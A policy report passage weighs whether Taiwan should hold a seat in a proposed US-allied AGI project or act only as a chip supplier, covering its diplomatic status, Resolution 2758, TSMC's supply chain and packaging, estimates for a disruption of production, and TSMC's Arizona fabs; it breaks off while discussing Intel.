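# Taiwan's Place in an Allied AI Project: Member or Supplier

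## The decision, the parties and the terms

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23.3 million people, across a strait from mainland China. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced computer chips, which companies use to train and run frontier AI systems. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island as its territory, and most states, including the United States, do not recognise it as a country.

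Researchers have proposed that the United States and a group of allies build advanced AI together, and any such project would depend heavily on chips from Taiwan. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a detailed plan from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very powerful AI, offers founding membership to countries essential to the chip supply chain but leaves Taiwan out. Taiwan attends meetings of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI and chip supply chains, but has not signed its declaration. Governments setting up an allied project would have to decide whether to admit Taiwan, rely on its chips without admitting it, or agree on something in between.

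### What an allied AI project would be

Forethought defines an international AGI project as one that the governments of several countries sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people. An allied AI project is the version that the United States and partner governments would run, and it could govern the most advanced AI as well as build it. It differs from regulated private development because governments sponsor it, from a purely American state programme because several countries oversee it, and from a global project under the United Nations because its membership is limited.

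How much the partners would share depends on the project's design. The plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) leaves the United States in charge day to day and gives other countries influence over a small number of decisions. A seat in such a project means formal membership, with a vote, duties and a share of the benefits. Under a plan like Forethought's, the vote would count for little outside those few decisions.

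No government appears to have set up a project of this kind. Forethought wrote in January 2026 of "various proposals", and described its own plan as closer to work in progress than to its usual publications. The nearest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, which is much looser. It rests on a declaration that does not appear to bind its signatories as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*; 24 countries had signed by September 2026. The new schemes at its June 2026 summit in Washington were a customs-clearance platform for trusted cargo, a training programme for engineers and entrepreneurs, and a declaration on AI policy, according to *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) from Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency. None of these involves governments training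 a model together. Pax Silica is therefore weak evidence about what an allied AI project would do with Taiwan, because giving Taiwan a seat at a non-binding summit commits the other participants to much less than giving it a vote in a binding organisation.

### Who recognises Taiwan

Taiwan's government still calls itself the Republic of China (ROC). The ROC was founded on the mainland in 1912, took control of Taiwan from Japan in 1945, and retreated to the island in 1949 after losing a civil war to the Communist Party. The United States continued to treat the ROC as the government of China until 1 January 1979, when Washington switched recognition to Beijing, according to *Taiwan* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress.

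Twelve states still have diplomatic relations with Taipei, the same number that Birchard and Carneri (2026) gave in July in *Why Taiwan's last 12 allies support it in US-China rivalry*. Seven are in Latin America and the Caribbean: Paraguay, Guatemala, Belize, Haiti, Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The others are Eswatini, three Pacific island states (Palau, Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands) and the Holy See. Some counts list eleven because they exclude the Holy See, which is not a UN member.

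Honduras could join the list. It broke off relations with Taiwan in 2023, but Nasry Asfura, its president since January 2026, campaigned on restoring them. In June his foreign ministry denied that any talks were taking place, according to La Prensa's *Taiwán siempre mantendrá una "actitud abierta" para restablecer relaciones con Honduras*. In September Taiwan's foreign minister met a Honduran congressman on a rare visit, but Focus Taiwan's *Honduran lawmaker visits Taiwan, meets with FM amid severed ties* (2026) still described the ties as severed.

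None of this helps much with an AI project. No state on the list makes advanced chips or trains frontier models, and every plausible founder recognises Beijing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the PRC requires its diplomatic partners to agree not to maintain official relations with Taiwan, so each founder would already have given some undertaking about those relations. Taiwan also relies on its own diplomatic partners to speak for it in bodies where it is absent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan and the International Community*. It would have no such partner in an allied AI project, so one of the founders would have to speak for it.

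### Resolution 2758

Beijing's main legal text is UN General Assembly Resolution 2758. The United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General* (1971) records that the Assembly adopted it on 25 October 1971 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution restored the PRC's rights in the UN, recognised Beijing's delegates as China's "only legitimate representatives" there, and removed the delegates of Chiang Kai-shek, then president of the ROC, from the UN and its related organisations. It does not mention Taiwan or the Republic of China by name, and it does not state who holds sovereignty over the island or whether Taiwan may join bodies outside the UN system.

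Beijing reads far more into the text. *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025), posted on the website of the Chinese Consulate General in Medan, argues that the resolution settled the representation of the whole of China, including Taiwan. On the missing names, Beijing argues that the government that signed the UN Charter in 1945 was China's, and that the PRC replaced it in 1949 within the same state. In Beijing's view, writing "Republic of China" into a 1971 resolution would therefore have conceded that the old government still existed. Beijing also cites opinions of the UN's legal office that treat Taiwan as "a province of China with no separate status".

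The United States rejects this reading. A US spokesperson accused Beijing of "intentional misuse and mischaracterization" of the resolution to isolate Taiwan, and since 2024 the parliaments of Australia, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, along with the European Parliament, have passed motions challenging China's interpretation, as the Congressional Research Service reports. Four of those countries are on Forethought's list of founders. These motions do not bind governments, though, and a minister who welcomed one might still balk at a treaty that names Taiwan.

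Beijing's argument about the names fairly explains why the drafters might have avoided them, but it doesn't make a decision about who represents China at the UN binding on every other organisation. The legal opinions are stronger evidence, but only of how the UN runs its own affairs. An allied AI project set up by agreement among its members would not be a UN body, and nothing in the resolution's operative text would stop them from including Taiwan. The constraint is the position each member has taken separately towards Beijing.

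### One policy, one principle

Beijing's one-China principle holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is an inalienable part of it, and that the PRC is its sole legal government. Under Washington's one-China policy, the United States "recognizes" the PRC as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. "One-China" Policy and Taiwan* (2025) explains that acknowledging the claim does not mean endorsing it. The policy draws on three US–China communiqués, the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, and the Six Assurances that the Reagan administration conveyed to Taipei in 1982. One of those assurances was that the United States had not agreed to take any position on sovereignty over Taiwan.

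Beijing overstates international agreement with its one-China principle when it claims that 183 countries have established relations with it on that basis. *Five One-Chinas*, Herscovitch's study for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sorts UN members into five groups, from "Team Taipei" to "Beijing Backers". Herscovitch warns that Beijing's wording is gaining ground, and considers this a bigger problem for Taiwan than the shrinking number of states that recognise it.

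Small changes of wording therefore matter. In September 2026, after President Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House, the US ambassador in Beijing said that policy on Taiwan had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Chinese officials had been pressing Washington to say that it "opposes" Taiwan independence, not merely that it does not support it. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Chinese state media reported that Trump had used the older wording, that the United States does not support independence, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*. Glaser (2026), in *US declaratory policy*, argues that Washington should stay committed to the one-China policy. That policy allows the United States to work with Taiwan on AI, but only unofficially. A founding seat, with Taiwan's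 ministers voting beside American ones, would strain that requirement regardless of Beijing's view.

### Why two offices sign for two governments

The Taiwan Relations Act is the US law that governs unofficial relations with Taiwan. Congress passed it when the Carter administration broke off official ties, and added security provisions of its own. Under the act, the United States is to supply Taiwan with the arms it needs for self-defence and keep the capacity to resist force or coercion against the island. The act includes boycotts and embargoes among the threats to peace in the region. It does not specify whether American forces would fight, a practice known as strategic ambiguity.

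Under the act, the United States conducts day-to-day dealings with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a private nonprofit corporation under contract to the State Department. US government personnel staff its Taipei office, which does much of the work of an embassy. Taiwan's counterpart in Washington is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). AIT and TECRO sign agreements between the two sides, so that neither government signs alongside the other. In the American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Declaration on 5G Security* (2020), the two offices act "on behalf of their respective authorities", which lets both governments endorse the text without either calling the other a government.

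Agreements between AIT and TECRO can cover a lot. The two offices signed the January 2026 trade deal, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taiwan* page, and the commitments made that month included pledges of $500 billion in Taiwanese investment in the United States. They also issued a joint statement in which Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica and promised to cooperate with its signatories. American officials have hinted that Taiwan may yet sign the declaration itself, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. But agreements between the two offices are bilateral. A project with ten members needs a way to name Taiwan in a common text, or to work with Taiwan while leaving it out of the text.

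### Foundries, leading-edge chips and packaging

Most companies that sell AI chips do not make them. Nvidia, for example, designs its processors and pays a foundry to produce them. A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs, and the largest is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). It builds billions of tiny switches, called transistors, in layers on a disc of silicon and cuts the disc into small rectangles called dies. Each new generation of the manufacturing process fits more transistors into the same area or lets them run on less power. Leading-edge chips are logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, made with the newest one or two generations of the process.

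A finished die still has to be packaged with memory to become an AI chip. The numbers that make up a model are stored in separate memory dies, and the processor sits idle while it waits for them. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory dies into one unit, close enough together to exchange data very quickly, and every top AI chip needs it. A country with a working leading-edge factory could therefore still have to send its dies abroad for packaging. The supply chain has other bottlenecks outside Taiwan. The machines that print the finest patterns come from ASML, a Dutch company, and much of the memory comes from South Korea, which helps explain why Forethought wants both countries as founders.

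### Three questions and four options

It is easy to run together three questions about Taiwan's place, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Whether the project needs Taiwan's output depends on where chip factories are, and the answer may change as TSMC and its rivals build elsewhere. Even if the project clearly needs that output, this doesn't settle whether Taiwan should be a member, since customers already buy from TSMC by contract.

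The project needs Taiwan's government as a party if it wants things that a company cannot promise. TSMC can sell chips and reserve capacity, but only a government can refuse export licences, decide which manufacturing processes may leave the island or put state protection around the plants. Even Forethought's plan relies on non-member countries committing not to supply states that break the project's rules, and Taiwan's commitment would have to come from Taipei. Making such commitments does not guarantee a seat, however. Taipei made large ones in the January 2026 trade deal and got no vote in anything. The government has its own reasons to want more than that. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026), a study of Taiwan's place in the chip industry, describes how Taiwan's foreign ministry has made "technology diplomacy" a core part of its outreach to advanced economies.

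Whether the project can include Taiwan's government without provoking Beijing depends as much on the name, legal form and date of its membership as on inclusion itself. One concern is that China would retaliate against Taiwan or the project's members. The other is that a seat for Taiwan would keep China from ever joining. Forethought gives this second concern as its reason for leaving Taiwan out of the founders, and its draft treaty later invites China and "Chinese Taipei", the name Taiwan uses in some international bodies, to join as ordinary members. A project that did not want to admit China could drop Forethought's reason but would still have to consider retaliation.

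Four options cover the range of possible arrangements:

- Supply only. The project or its members obtain chips through contracts, investment and trade deals, and Taiwan stays outside. The January 2026 trade deal is the model.
- Parallel track. Taiwan stays outside the multilateral project but makes a matching bilateral arrangement with the United States through AIT and TECRO, as it did with the joint statement on Pax Silica.
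- Participation under an agreed name. Taiwan takes part in the project itself, possibly with a vote, under a name such as "Chinese Taipei" that does not imply statehood.
- Founding seat. Taiwan joins at the start on the same footing as the other founders, with a vote, duties and a share of the benefits.

All of them require agreement from Taipei, where one party holds the presidency and two opposition parties together control the legislature.

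## Measuring what an AI project needs from Taiwan

Whether an allied project needs Taiwan's output depends on which steps in building an AI server happen there and whether anyone elsewhere can do them at the same scale. This section follows one part of the server, the accelerator, a processor that performs the huge numbers of parallel calculations behind an AI model. The example is Nvidia's B200, from its Blackwell generation, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has estimated what goes into one. Nvidia's newer generation, Vera Rubin, is already in full production, but the public estimates for Blackwell are more complete.

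### From chip design to server rack

Most AI chip design happens in the United States. The four largest designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, though Alchip, a Taiwanese firm, helps Amazon with its Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

TSMC then makes the compute dies. A B200 contains two of them, each about 800 square millimetres, which TSMC prints on 12-inch wafers with its 4 nm process. The term "4 nm" refers to a manufacturing generation in the same family as 5 nm, and no longer to the size of anything on the chip. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has between 85% and 95% of world capacity at 5 nm and below. Taiwan's share is a little lower because TSMC also makes chips in Arizona, where one of six planned factories was running in May 2026, according to the Stimson Center.

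High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips, comes mainly from outside Taiwan. Its three makers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, which also runs memory plants in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies memory as the main bottleneck in the second half of 2025, when the four American designers used nearly all of the world's supply, and reports that the shortage will probably last through 2027. Even with Taiwan's full cooperation, a project could therefore run short of accelerators if it couldn't get enough memory from South Korea.

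TSMC joins the dies and the memory in Taiwan, using a packaging method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) that places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes CoWoS capacity as "essentially controlled by TSMC". Almost all of TSMC's packaging plants are on the island. The four designers used about 98% of this capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and about 84% a year later, after TSMC had roughly doubled it.

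Some of the overflow goes to ASE, a Taiwanese company that is the world's largest packaging and testing firm. The website Live in the Future reports that ASE expects its advanced-packaging revenue to double in 2026 as TSMC passes work on. Nvidia names other Taiwanese firms involved in this work: SPIL, which packages chips; KYEC, which tests them; and Kinsus and Unimicron, which make the substrates the chips sit on.

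Server makers then mount the finished accelerators on circuit boards, put the boards into trays and build the trays into racks. Nvidia's flagship unit is the NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators designed to work as a single machine. Taiwan's Foxconn is Nvidia's largest AI server maker, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026). Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Inventec and Pegatron are also Taiwanese. Their American competitors include Dell, HPE and Supermicro.

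But a Taiwanese server maker need not build its servers in Taiwan. Nvidia counts more than 350 factories in 30 countries working on Vera Rubin systems, and 150 partners in Taiwan, but doesn't say how much each country produces. Foxconn has long assembled servers in Mexico, and in 2025 Nvidia announced plants in Texas with both Foxconn and Wistron. At a Taipei trade show in September 2026, Foxconn's chairman said that companies now had to "make with Taiwan, not in Taiwan", and ASE's chief operating officer agreed. Final assembly is spreading abroad, but no reliable figure for the Mexican or American share appears to be public. Many of the parts still come from Taiwan, where Nvidia says more than a million rack components come together across 25 factory sites.

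Cooling is the least documented step. Liquid carries the heat out of these racks, and Taiwanese suppliers of cooling parts, such as Asia Vital Components, compete with American ones such as Vertiv. Epoch AI's estimates cover chips but not cooling, networking or power equipment, so they don't measure how much of that equipment Taiwan supplies. Assembling servers and making cooling parts look easier to move out of Taiwan than packaging, since factories in many countries already do similar work.

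### Why published shares differ

Published figures for Taiwan's share of chipmaking range from about a fifth to more than nine-tenths, mostly because they count different things. The US International Trade Commission's 2023 estimates, which *Beyond the Silicon Shield* cites, give Taiwan about 21% of the world's chip manufacturing capacity, more than a third of all logic chips, and around 92% of logic chips below 10 nm. The 21% is low because it includes the older kinds of chip that cars, appliances and power supplies mostly use, which factories in many countries make. The 92% is closer to what an AI project needs, but it includes processors for phones and laptops.

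Market researchers usually measure TSMC's share of foundry revenue. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives the company 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, China's largest foundry. Counterpoint Research gives TSMC 73% for the same quarter. TrendForce's full-year share for TSMC rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, as Focus Taiwan reported. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have 44% in 2026 of a wider market that also includes companies making non-memory chips of their own design. None of these figures is Taiwan's share, since TSMC earns money abroad and other Taiwanese foundries earn money too.

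Looking only at the newest process would understate Taiwan's importance. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those products were a PC processor and a phone chip. Blackwell accelerators use 4 nm and Rubin uses 3 nm, and TSMC had no spare capacity at either in the second quarter.

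Measuring Taiwan's contribution by its share of cost would also mislead, because an accelerator can't work without its compute dies, however little they cost. By the end of 2025, memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, packaging 15% and logic dies only 13–14%, according to Epoch AI. On that measure, Taiwan contributes less than a third and South Korea looks like the more important partner.

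The relevant measure is the share of the project's accelerators that need at least one production step in Taiwan. For chips designed by American companies, that share is close to 100%, because even dies made in Arizona generally need TSMC's packaging in Taiwan. The Stimson Center's figure of about 90% for the most advanced logic chips is a reasonable estimate for the dies alone.

### A cluster of 100,000 accelerators

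Suppose the project wants a cluster of 100,000 B200s. The estimate below uses Epoch AI's formulas and its yields, meaning the fraction of dies or packages that work. It makes these assumptions:

- A wafer has room for about 62 dies of 800 square millimetres, after a 3 mm loss at the edge. Each accelerator needs two, so a wafer could supply 31 accelerators if every die worked.
- 60% of the dies work. Epoch AI's range is 40% to 70%.
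- 80% of the packages work, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range of 65% to 95%. When a package fails, its dies and memory are lost with it.
- Each accelerator carries eight stacks of memory. Together with the two dies they cover about 2,570 square millimetres, and a packaging wafer holds about 15 such packages once gaps and edges are allowed for. This number is an inference from the chip's size, with a plausible range of 14 to 16.
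- Each rack holds 72 accelerators, and the project buys no spares.
- 90% of the dies come from Taiwan, and all of the packaging happens there.

The two wafer calculations are then:

Logic wafers = 100,000 ÷ (31 × 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 6,700

Packaging wafers = 100,000 ÷ (15 × 0.8) ≈ 8,300

| Item | Central estimate | Range | Passing through Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 6,700 | 4,900–12,400 | about 6,000 |
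| Memory stacks | 1,000,000 | 840,000–1,230,000 | all, for packaging |
| Packaging wafers | 8,300 | 6,600–11,000 | all |
| Finished accelerators | 100,000 | | all |
| Racks | 1,389 | | unknown for assembly |

The packaging estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's totals. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 packaging wafers in 2025, and elsewhere assumes 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units. Dividing the wafers by the units gives about 7,900 wafers per 100,000 accelerators, although the wafer total also covers some older chips.

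Rubin seems to need more wafers than Blackwell. Kandek (2026), a personal blog, gives about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory for one gigawatt of Rubin-class computing. If each accelerator draws 3 kilowatts, including its share of the processors, networking and cooling around it, 100,000 of them draw 0.3 gigawatts and need about 16,500 wafers at 3 nm, 1,800 at 5 nm and 51,000 of memory. The 3 nm figure is about two and a half times the Blackwell estimate, probably because it also covers other chips in the rack and because yields on a newer process are lower. This is a rough check that depends heavily on the 3-kilowatt assumption.

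These quantities are small next to what TSMC produces. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 576,000 wafers in the 5 nm family in the last quarter of 2025, so the Blackwell cluster would take about one day's output. Packaging would take about four days of TSMC's capacity at the end-2025 rate of roughly 70,000 wafers a month, or two days at the 125,000 a month that Zeng gives as TSMC's target. Nearly every accelerator the project buys would still have to pass through Taiwan. TSMC's lines are full, so some other customer would have to wait, but a large buyer can usually pay for priority.

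### If production in Taiwan stopped

The effect of a halt depends on how much of the island's industry stops. If only the wafer factories stopped, packaging could continue with dies already made. Epoch AI estimates that a chip's dies leave the factory roughly 10 weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, so buyers might notice little for two months. They would then face a supply gap at least as long as the halt, even if the factories had already restarted. A blockade or a war would be worse, because dies, half-finished packages and parts would all be stuck on the island.

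For that worse case, the first step is to estimate how many finished chips would already be available. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026, valued at production cost. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory to data-centre processors. Subtracting an estimated 700,000 older H200 chips, which Nvidia reportedly meant for China, leaves about $4–5 billion of current accelerators. Nvidia's components cost about $13.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $4.5 billion a month, so this stock was worth about one month of production. The H200s, if still unsold, would add about two weeks by cost. Nvidia doesn't disclose where it holds its stock.

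Epoch AI also estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 10% a month. Suppose that this growth would have continued, that the stock covers one month of deliveries, and that producers outside Taiwan then supply 10% of the planned additions.

| Time since the halt | Planned growth in total capacity | Growth with the halt | Planned new capacity lost |
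|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 10% | almost none |
| 6 months | 82% | 18% | 78% |
| 12 months | 230% | 32% | 86% |

After a year the world would have about 1.3 times the computing capacity it started with, instead of 3.3 times. Doubling the stock to two months would lower the twelve-month loss only to 81%. If other producers produced 25% of the planned additions, the loss would be 72%. The one-month result is the least certain, because most of that month's additions would also be lost if the finished chips were stuck in Taiwan.

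The 10% for other producers is a guess, and it may be too low. The four American designers used only about 10% of the world's advanced logic capacity in 2025, and companies other than TSMC hold between 5% and 15% of it. If those companies dropped their phone and PC customers, they could in theory make about as many AI wafers as the designers used that year. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* also expects the United States to keep TSMC's Arizona factory and whatever Intel can produce.

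Moving production would be much slower than this arithmetic suggests. Engineers design each accelerator for a particular company's process, and reworking it for another can take a year or more. The dies would also need packaging, where TSMC's position is strongest. Intel's rival packaging technology, EMIB, could take on "meaningful volume" by late 2026, according to Live in the Future, but that is a forecast from a weak source. AI's demand for wafers is also growing quickly as Rubin moves to 3 nm, so last year's 10% understates what the replacements would have to make. The guess of 10% therefore looks high for the first six months and could be too low by the twelfth month.

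Taiwan's factories could halt without a war over Taiwan, because they depend on imports. One of these is helium, and the Stimson Center reports that Qatar, the source of 34% of the world's supply, had to stop production because of the war in Iran. China's exports to Taiwan of germanium, another chipmaking material, fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Shortages like these would more plausibly slow the factories than close them, so the table above describes something close to the worst case.

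Existing data centres would keep running during a halt. Nvidia alone sold about 680,000 H100 and H200 accelerators in the last quarter of 2024, so a government that wanted 100,000 could take them from computers already in use, though the current users would lose that capacity. A halt would therefore be unlikely to stop an allied project from starting. It would mainly prevent the project, and any rival that relies on the same factories, from growing.

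### From indispensable supplier to necessary member

Buyers can already get Taiwan's chips by contract, so these numbers don't show that Taiwan must have a seat. If being indispensable were enough, Qatar would also need a vote on how to train AI models because of its helium. Under Forethought's plan, which leaves Taiwan out, being essential to the chip supply chain isn't enough for membership.

The argument for a seat also depends on the premise that someone could withhold, divert or destroy Taiwan's supply in a way that only membership would prevent. Its supporters have to show that a seat would work where a contract, a trade deal or a bilateral agreement would fail.

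Withholding is the easiest problem to deal with without making Taiwan a member. Taipei could refuse export licences, or TSMC could put other customers first. But the project would need only days of TSMC's output for each cluster, and buyers can pay for priority. Epoch AI notes that major customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix, including the machines, and this did not require making South Korea a member of any project. Membership would help only if Taipei might hold back chips for political reasons and would give up that option in exchange for a vote but not for money or protection.

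Diversion, meaning that chips or manufacturing knowledge reach a rival, is harder to prevent by contract because the project would depend on Taipei to enforce export controls. Taipei might enforce them more willingly if it had a say in the rules, but it would have its own reasons to keep advanced technology away from Beijing even if it were not a member.

The destruction of Taiwan's chip plants would harm the project most. Giving Taiwan a seat in the project would not help with an earthquake or a helium shortage. It would help against an attack only if it made Beijing less likely to attack or the other members more likely to defend the island, and it could make an attack more likely if Beijing saw it as a step towards independence.

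## Judging how much TSMC's factories abroad can replace

Factories outside Taiwan would protect an allied project against losing the island's output, whether or not Taiwan were a member. TSMC is building them in the United States, Japan and Germany, and several rivals also want to make leading-edge chips. How much protection the factories offer depends on which chips they can make, when they open and what they still need from Taiwan.

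### TSMC's sites at the end of 2026

Only one of TSMC's factories abroad makes chips advanced enough for AI accelerators. This factory, TSMC's first in Arizona, has mass-produced 4 nm chips since late 2024. It is part of a growing complex near Phoenix that makes chips for Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). Plant Services' *TSMC to invest $100 billion to expand semiconductor manufacturing facilities in Arizona* describes the factory's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan but gives no figure. The factory also contributes to TSMC's profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, July 2026).

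TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab and is installing the machines. It originally planned to start making 3 nm chips there in 2028 but now expects to start in the third quarter of 2027. Chen reports that machines for the third fab will arrive in September 2027. 周 writes in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, an article from the Taiwanese financial press, that the third fab could start production as early as 2028. President Trump plans to speak at the groundbreaking for the fifth phase on 4 December 2026.

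| Site | Process | Announced wafers per month | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona fab 1 | 4 nm | 20,000–25,000 | in volume production since late 2024 |
| Arizona fab 2 | 3 nm | about 25,000 | installing machines; production from 3Q 2027 |
| Arizona fab 3 | 2 nm class | no figure | under construction; production in 2028 at the earliest |
| Arizona fabs 4 and 5 | 2 nm class or newer | no figure | preparing the site; groundbreaking in December |
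| Kumamoto fab 1 | 12 to 28 nm | 55,000 | in volume production since late 2024 |
| Kumamoto fab 2 | 3 nm | no figure | under construction; production in 2028 |
| Dresden | 12 to 28 nm | 40,000 | under construction |

The wafer figures come from TSMC's original announcements and may not match what the fabs produce today. In 2020 the company planned 20,000 wafers a month for Arizona, and in 2022 it said the first two fabs would together make more than 600,000 a year, or about 25,000 a month each.

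The first Kumamoto fab and the Dresden fab would not help an AI project. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) describes Kumamoto's expansion as capacity for camera sensors and Dresden's as capacity for cars and industry. The second Kumamoto fab matters more because it would make 3 nm chips, and Nvidia's Rubin accelerators use 3 nm.

### From $12 billion to $265 billion

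In May 2020, TSMC planned to invest $12 billion in Arizona. The figure rose to $40 billion after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip plants in the United States. By November 2024 the plan had reached $65 billion for three fabs, and the US Commerce Department had finalised $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*. TSMC pledged another $100 billion in March 2025 and a further $100 billion in July 2026, according to Capacity's *TSMC posts record profit* (2026).

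The total is more than four times TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026 ($60–64 billion), and nobody has said when the company will spend it all. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in July that he had a plan for the new money but no "firm schedule", and that the pace would depend on the market. Plant Services describes the July addition as four more fabs at 2 nm or better, but Wei said "four or more" and confirmed that this number included packaging plants.

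TSMC is considering a $22 billion plant in Texas and has given further additions in Arizona lower priority, according to *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* (Mencinger, 2026). The $265 billion therefore shows what TSMC intends to invest, but the dates on which machines arrive are a better guide to what an AI project could count on.

### The N-2 rule

Taiwan's N-2 rule requires chip processes used abroad to trail the newest one at home by two generations. The government applies the rule when deciding whether to approve TSMC's overseas plans. Focus Taiwan reported one such approval alongside the decision to make 3 nm chips in Kumamoto.

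How much this limits Arizona depends on how the government counts generations. The newest process in Taiwan is 2 nm, which entered volume production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). One generation back is 3 nm, and two back is the 5 nm family, which includes the 4 nm process that Arizona runs today, so Arizona now complies however the government counts.

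The next steps are harder to fit to the rule. TSMC calls its A14 process, planned for volume production in 2028, a full generation beyond 2 nm. Between the two comes A16, which moves the chip's power wiring to the back of the wafer. 周 reports that A16 would be ready for production in the second half of 2026, though volumes depend on customers' product schedules. If only full generations count, TSMC could not make 3 nm chips abroad until 2028, yet it plans to start in Arizona in 2027. If A16 also counts as a generation, the plans fit the rule almost exactly: 3 nm production can move abroad once A16 is in volume production, and 2 nm can follow once A14 is. This suggests that the government either counts A16 as a generation or makes exceptions.

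Arizona's lag behind Taiwan, measured in months, is shorter for each new process. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2022, and Arizona will start about 57 months later. If the third Arizona fab starts 2 nm production in 2028, it will be 27 to 36 months behind Taiwan. A strict count of process generations would keep 2 nm production in Taiwan until the process after A14 arrives, probably around 2031, which would make the lag more than five years.

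The rule hurts AI developers less than it does phone makers, because accelerators rarely use the newest process. TSMC's Arizona factories could make dies for Rubin-class accelerators from late 2027, about a year after Rubin reached full production.

### Could Arizona run for a year alone?

Packaging is the most serious way TSMC's Arizona factories still depend on Taiwan. In January 2026 TSMC was applying for permits to build its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona. In October, Wei was still evaluating packaging capacity in the United States and discussing specifications with customers, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. Amkor, an American packaging company, announced in 2025 that its plant near Phoenix would start production in early 2028. Until one of these plants opens, most Arizona dies meant for AI accelerators still have to cross the Pacific for packaging.

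The packaging technology is also changing. TSMC plans a version of CoWoS for 2028 that can join up to 20 stacks of memory in one package, according to 周, compared with eight in a B200. A new plant abroad would have to open on time and keep up with these changes.

TSMC's factories abroad also depend on research in Taiwan, though losing it would affect them more slowly. TSMC develops new processes in Taiwan and starts production there, and Wei says a process such as A14 takes five to seven years to develop, build and bring to full volume. Losing the Taiwanese teams would not stop Arizona from running its existing processes, but it would halt or badly delay the next ones.

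TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona. If Taiwan were cut off, they would have to fix unfamiliar faults on a production line without the engineers who designed the process. A fab could keep making designs for which it already had masks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, but a new design would need a mask shop able to handle the most advanced patterns.

The supply of chemicals and spare parts is the least certain. Toolmakers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could still ship parts to Arizona, but some materials come from Taiwanese suppliers. The Stimson Center counts more than 300 companies in Taiwan's chip industry and considers the cluster difficult to replicate. Moving production to Arizona also would not remove the risk that China restricts exports of rare-earth parts, because the machines there need them too. TSMC has begun looking for equipment that uses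 fewer of these parts in case that happens, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

The first Arizona fab could probably keep making existing 4 nm products for several months, and perhaps for a year with falling yields. This estimate is based on the list of inputs, since no public test of the fab's independence seems to exist. TSMC aims to build up to what it calls an independent cluster in Arizona.

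The fab's output would be large by AI standards. The previous section's estimate was about 6,700 logic wafers for 100,000 B200 accelerators. At 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month, fab 1 could supply dies for 300,000 to 370,000 accelerators a month, a rate close to Nvidia's total Blackwell output in 2025. Reaching that output would displace every other customer, and nobody outside Taiwan could package that many dies.

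### Intel, Samsung, Rapidus and Terafab

Intel is the only American company with a process in the 2 nm class. It put that process, called 18A, into mass production in Arizona in 2025, according to a news report reposted in SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. By that measure, Intel is at least two years ahead of TSMC's Arizona plants, but a large order from an outside AI designer would be a much better test.

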